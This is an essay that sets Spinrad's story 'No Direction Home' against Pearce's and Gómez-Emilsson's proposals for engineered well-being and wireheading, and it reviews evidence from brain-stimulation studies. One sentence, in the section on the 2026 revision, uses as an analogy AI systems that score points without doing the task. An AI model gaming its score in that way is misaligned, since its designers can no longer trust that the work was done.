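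John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who had experienced both. Jonesy is the best person in the scene to ask, since he has presumably spent most of his life on the same sorts of drugs as his friend. He is sure that what he sees now is the truth, and he badly wants it to stop.

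## The hedonist answer

People who want to redesign mood can agree that things go badly for Jonesy but argue that Spinrad imagined poor drugs and that better technology would avoid the trap. David Pearce and Andrés Gómez-Emilsson have each developed an answer like this. Neither seems to have discussed "No Direction Home," but they worry about many of the same dangers.

### Happiness that responds to events

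Pearce, a British philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, set out his position in *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, a 1999 essay on his website, HedWeb. Paradise engineering is his name for using biotechnology to replace suffering with lasting well-being. He dismisses drugs and electrodes as "dirty and inelegant stopgaps." He would rather change people's genes so that they are born with a much higher hedonic baseline and don't need to take anything.

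Pearce wants to raise everyone's whole range of moods but keep the variation, because moods carry information. Pain warns an animal that something is wrong, and pleasure encourages it to carry on. In HedWeb's *JANUARY* (2026), a collection of his recent posts, he writes that uniform well-being would mean giving up this signaling, perhaps by handing the job to machines that feel nothing. He compares the range he wants to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is pleasant throughout. The EA Forum's *David Pearce* entry gives his phrase for this, "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss." People would still feel worse when things went wrong, though their worst moments might be better than our best ones.

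Kip's happiness fails this test. When his friend tells him that everything is horrible, Kip's mood hardly changes. Someone built to Pearce's specification would feel less happy, and so would have a reason to pay attention. People in Spinrad's America can buy many different moods, but they choose them in advance, so they learn very little from them about what is going on around them.

Pearce's essay also suggests an explanation for Jonesy's despair. Pearce thinks evolution attached feelings to thoughts about the world because a bad feeling about nothing in particular would not have helped an animal survive. People therefore feel bad "about" things, sometimes obscure ones. On this account, Jonesy's brain is in a bad state, and he experiences the badness as a property of the universe. If his baseline mood were higher, he might find the same facts about vacuum and decay interesting. But the explanation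 applies equally well to Kip, who may be mistaking a good brain state for a property of the sunlight.

Pearce is a hedonist, but an unusual one. In a 2025 interview on HedWeb, he calls himself a "hardcore" negative utilitarian, meaning that he puts relieving suffering ahead of creating happiness, even when a little suffering would bring about much more happiness. He would presumably worry about Jonesy first, since on this view no amount of bliss for Kip could make up for Jonesy's misery. He might also say that Spinrad's America has done things in the wrong order. A podcast highlight among his January posts reads, "Don't explore psychedelia until we've sorted out our reward circuitry."

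In the 1999 essay, though, he mentions a prediction that people will someday be no more able to imagine suffering than we are to imagine being a bat, and he presents this as part of paradise. This is awkward for his position, because Kip can already barely imagine suffering, and that makes him a poor friend.

The essay has a 2026 revision, *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering* (Pearce, 2026). It bears Pearce's name, but HedWeb (2026) preserves a chat in which Anthropic's model Claude produced the text from a one-line request. The revision adds research on brain implants, psychedelic therapy and the genetics of well-being, and changes the estimate of when the technology will arrive from centuries to decades.

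The revision also includes a reply to a newer objection, which compares people with engineered moods to AI systems that score points without doing the task. The reply is that such a system exploits a gap between its score and what its designers wanted, whereas nobody designed humans to flourish and then used pleasure to measure whether they did. This weakens the analogy but is less effective against Nozick's experience machine, which doesn't depend on it.

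### Gómez-Emilsson's cycle

Gómez-Emilsson works at the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies consciousness, and he is happy to use the word "wireheading" for what he wants. Gómez-Emilsson (2016), in *Wireheading Done Right*, begins with how moods fade. He borrows a model by Oravecz, Tuerlinckx and Vandekerckhove in which a person's mood wanders at random while something pulls it back toward a personal baseline. The pull gets stronger as the mood moves farther away. In simplified form:

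change in mood = speed of return × (baseline − present mood) + random jolts

A drug changes the present mood, while Pearce wants to change the baseline. Suppose Jonesy's baseline is 0, the sight of the sober universe lowers his mood by 8 points, and his mood moves halfway back to baseline every hour. Ignoring the random jolts, his mood rises from −8 to −4 after one hour and −2 after two. With a baseline of +5, the same shock would take him to −3, and he would be back above zero in about forty minutes.

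A raised baseline would have made Jonesy's experience milder and shorter but wouldn't have prevented it. To keep him above zero throughout, the engineers would have to raise the baseline further or make the shock smaller. Making every shock smaller would make it harder to tell a disaster from a nuisance, a distinction Pearce wants to keep.

Some moods seem to resist the pull. Gómez-Emilsson had studied a social network where hundreds of thousands of users chose from 176 words to record their feelings. Those who chose "blessed," "blissful" or "loved" tended to stay in good moods unusually long, and people who gave religious or spiritual reasons did especially well. This looks encouraging for the cardinals' psychedelic wafer, but the long good moods may have come from having a faith and a congregation, and a wafer could supply the feeling without either.

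Gómez-Emilsson distinguishes three kinds of euphoria: fast, as from stimulants or anticipation; slow, as from opioids or a hug; and spiritual, which people seek through meditation, philosophy or psychedelics. He thinks people who chase the fast or slow kind with today's drugs will trigger counter-reactions in the brain, much as Solomon and Corbit described. An electrode might avoid those counter-reactions, but its user could get stuck on one pleasure and neglect everything else. Fast euphoria is especially risky because it also reinforces whatever the person is doing. He notes that people on methamphetamine may repeat the same pleasant task for tens of hours.

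He also worries about a society that errs in the opposite direction by rewarding minds that don't care how anyone feels. He calls these minds "pure replicators" because they devote everything to surviving and reproducing. He sees an early sign of them in the coworker who takes modafinil, a wakefulness drug, to earn more money. Spinrad's general is closer to this danger than to wireheading, since he wants a working garrison and he cares about its moods mainly when they interfere with the work.

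Gómez-Emilsson's remedy is to rewire the brain so that each kind of euphoria temporarily weakens itself and makes another kind easier to feel. He imagines two successful wireheads, Link and Leona, who are highly motivated in the morning, creative and spiritual in the afternoon, and deeply relaxed at night. They are always happy but never feel compelled to stay in one state. He also wants such people to be able to escape mental loops and to have a reasonably accurate picture of their surroundings.

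This would probably have helped Jonesy, who keeps thinking about machinery, and by evening it would have moved Kip on to something quieter. It might not have helped them understand each other. Gómez-Emilsson wants an accurate picture because people need it to survive and make a living, and Kip could do both without understanding what is wrong with his friend.

In both the cycle and the Moonbase treatment, one state corrects another. But Gómez-Emilsson's cycle is supposed to return to its starting point, while the Moonbase treatment may need a third drug and then a fourth. Designers would have to know the side effects in advance to build a closed cycle, and the scientist on Moonbase evidently didn't. Gómez-Emilsson expects the research to cost billions of dollars and involve hundreds of thousands of people experimenting with drugs, implants and genes over the coming centuries.

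Gene editing might not end the chain of corrections either. In his January posts, Pearce lists about a dozen genes that, if modified, might make unpleasant experiences much less distressing. He admits that many genes influence mood together, that one gene often affects several traits, and that the results depend on development and environment. One edit might therefore require another, and a person can't stop a genetic edit the way they can stop taking a drug. Pearce had already asked in 1999 whether botched paradise engineering could make life worse.

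The economy Gómez-Emilsson hopes for is close to Spinrad's premise. People would explore states of consciousness, discover valuable ones and sell the knowledge of how to reach them. He imagines "Super-Shulgin Academies," named after Alexander Shulgin, a chemist who made new psychedelics in a laboratory at his California home. Spinrad's garage chemists would fit in there, but they expect a multinational to copy their discoveries, while Gómez-Emilsson expects everyone to benefit from each one.

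More recently, his institute has given some attention to extreme pain. Pearce's January posts praise Gómez-Emilsson and his team for starting ClusterFree, a campaign to relieve cluster headaches. Relieving this pain is much easier to defend than perpetual euphoria, and few of the objections to Kip's way of life would apply to it.

### Whether Spinrad's America is wireheading

Spinrad's characters can buy hundreds of states of mind, so they don't much resemble a rat pressing a single lever. Most of their drugs are also psychedelics, which are the wrong type for wireheading in the strict sense. Gómez-Emilsson notes that psychedelics can produce intense pleasure without acting directly on the brain's pleasure centers. They can also cause intense suffering, which makes them a strange choice for maximizing pleasure.

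The term "wireheading" fits some scenes better than others. The Moonbase staff want relief from panic, so their first drug is closer to medicine, and the second is meant to reduce a pleasure. The wafer, even if it supplies only a feeling, is closer to Nozick's machine than to the rat's electrode. Kip fits the term best, because he values his state for how good it feels and needs no other reason to prefer it. The variety of his pleasures doesn't rule out wireheading, since a person could choose a different pleasure every day and still use each one as the rat uses its lever.

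### Tolerance to the electrode

Pearce claims in his 1999 essay that people can tire of any food, lover or hobby but develop no tolerance to pleasure itself, and that electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centers "never palls." If he is right, drugs cause the trap in the story, and wireheading by electrode could avoid it. Pearce cites no study of tolerance. Gómez-Emilsson repeats the claim and cites Pearce. Taylor makes a similar claim in a student paper, *Wireheading* (2012), without naming a source.

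Animal studies give it some support. Pearce reports that rats may press a lever up to 10,000 times an hour when the electrode is in the most rewarding areas. They will press for a day and a night without rest, and will cross an electrified grid to reach the lever. In 1958 Olds found that rats stimulated in the hypothalamus pressed until they were exhausted, but those stimulated farther forward, including in the septal area, slowed down after several hours.

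A better test of tolerance is whether a rat needs more current over the weeks. The smallest current a trained rat will work for tends to stay fairly steady, and researchers use it to measure the effects of drugs. Athina Markou and George Koob reported in 1991 that this threshold rose after rats had binged on cocaine. The difference between cocaine and current is good evidence for Pearce. But rats in such experiments usually get the current in short daily sessions, while a person who wanted lifelong bliss would need it for years.

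The 2026 revision undermines the claim in another way. Drawing on the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking, it describes the rat as "urgently miserable," driven by a craving that pressing the lever never satisfies. This helps the case for paradise engineering because it makes the rat a poor example of happiness. But if the rat presses because of craving, a week of steady pressing shows only that the craving hasn't faded. The pleasure may have faded or never been very great.

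People can at least say what they feel, and the most famous reports come from patients of Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans. Taylor takes the details from a popular 1986 book. Between 1950 and 1952, Heath put electrodes into the brains of 26 severely mentally ill people. Stimulating the septal area gave them pleasure, relieved pain and sometimes stopped violent episodes. A severely depressed woman told him he must be "hitting some goody place." One depressed man with a remote control stimulated himself 1,500 times an hour, and the staff had to take the device away. Heath said that people stimulated themselves like this only when they felt bad.

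That rate is probably too high. In 1972 Heath described a patient called B-19 who pressed up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff disconnected him. B-19 was a depressed gay man of 24. Heath was using the stimulation to try to make him heterosexual, and arranged for a prostitute to visit the laboratory. Spinrad had published his Moonbase scene a year earlier, and Heath's experiment rests on the same assumption, that homosexuality is a fault to correct by acting on the brain.

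These cases are weak evidence about tolerance. Heath's patients were very ill, there was no proper comparison group, and hours of stimulation can't show what would happen over years. Patients also didn't always press a button often because it gave them pleasure. In 1963 Heath described a man for whom the button he pressed most produced the irritating feeling that he was about to remember something. Berridge has since questioned whether B-19 enjoyed the current as much as he wanted it. Many of the patients were in no position to refuse, and the psychologist Alan Baumeister concluded in a 2000 review that the Tulane program was dubious even by the standards of its own time.

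Taylor also discusses the woman who stimulated herself all day with her pain implant, and points out that she had a history of addiction and that her device was not designed for pleasure. Both facts make her a poor guide to what most people would do. But if we dismiss her case as evidence against the electrode, we can hardly cite Heath's patients in its favor.

### Judging a mood from inside it

Critics can grant all of Pearce's distinctions and still point out that no treatment has been shown to give healthy people a lasting rise in baseline mood while leaving their moods responsive to events. Brain implants for severe depression are the nearest attempt, and the revision describes patients whose interests broaden once the current is on. In the largest controlled trial of that brain target, which Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues published in 2017, 20 percent of patients had improved substantially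 after six months of stimulation, compared with 17 percent of those whose implants were switched off. About half had improved after two years, but by then everyone was receiving stimulation, so there was no comparison group.

Pearce's best evidence comes from "hyperthymics," people born with a tendency to be in an unusually good mood most of the time. He points especially to Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels almost no pain or anxiety because of rare genetic mutations. She worked and raised a family, and doctors discovered her condition only in her sixties, which suggests that someone with a very high baseline mood can live an ordinary life. But she has also burned herself without noticing until she smelled it, so she lacks at least one useful signal. Nobody designed her mutations, so her case doesn't show whether anyone could produce the benefits on purpose.

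Critics can also object that people with altered moods are poor judges of the alteration. Cameron thought her own mood was normal, and Kip doesn't suspect that anything is missing from his.

Pearce's best reply is that unaltered people aren't neutral judges either. Natural selection favored a good deal of anxiety and discontent because they helped our ancestors reproduce. So a gloomy person's view of happiness is no more trustworthy than a cheerful person's view of gloom just because the gloomy view is natural. Taylor makes a similar point by imagining depressed cynics who sneer at the "false happiness" of everyone else.

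The reply is good, but it puts Jonesy and Kip on an equal footing and doesn't show that Kip is right. Mill's comparison might help decide between them, but Pearce's own plan would produce few people who had lived with both kinds of mood. He wants prospective parents to be able to choose low-suffering genomes for their children, who would grow up, like Kip, with no other mood to compare theirs with. If the engineering worked as he hopes, these children would at least notice when a friend was unhappy.
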